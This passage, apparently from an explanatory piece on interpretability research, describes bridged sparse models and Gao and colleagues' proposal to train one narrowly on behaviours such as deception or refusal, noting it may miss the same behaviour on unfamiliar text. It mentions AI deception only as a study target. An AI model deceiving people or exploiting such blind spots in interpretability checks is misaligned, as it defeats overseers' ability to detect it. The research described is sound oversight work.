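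A bridged model still needs the compute-intensive sparse training described earlier, which limits how far researchers can take the method. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. The translation would then be reliable only for text like the training examples, and a dense model might produce the same behaviour in a different way on other text.
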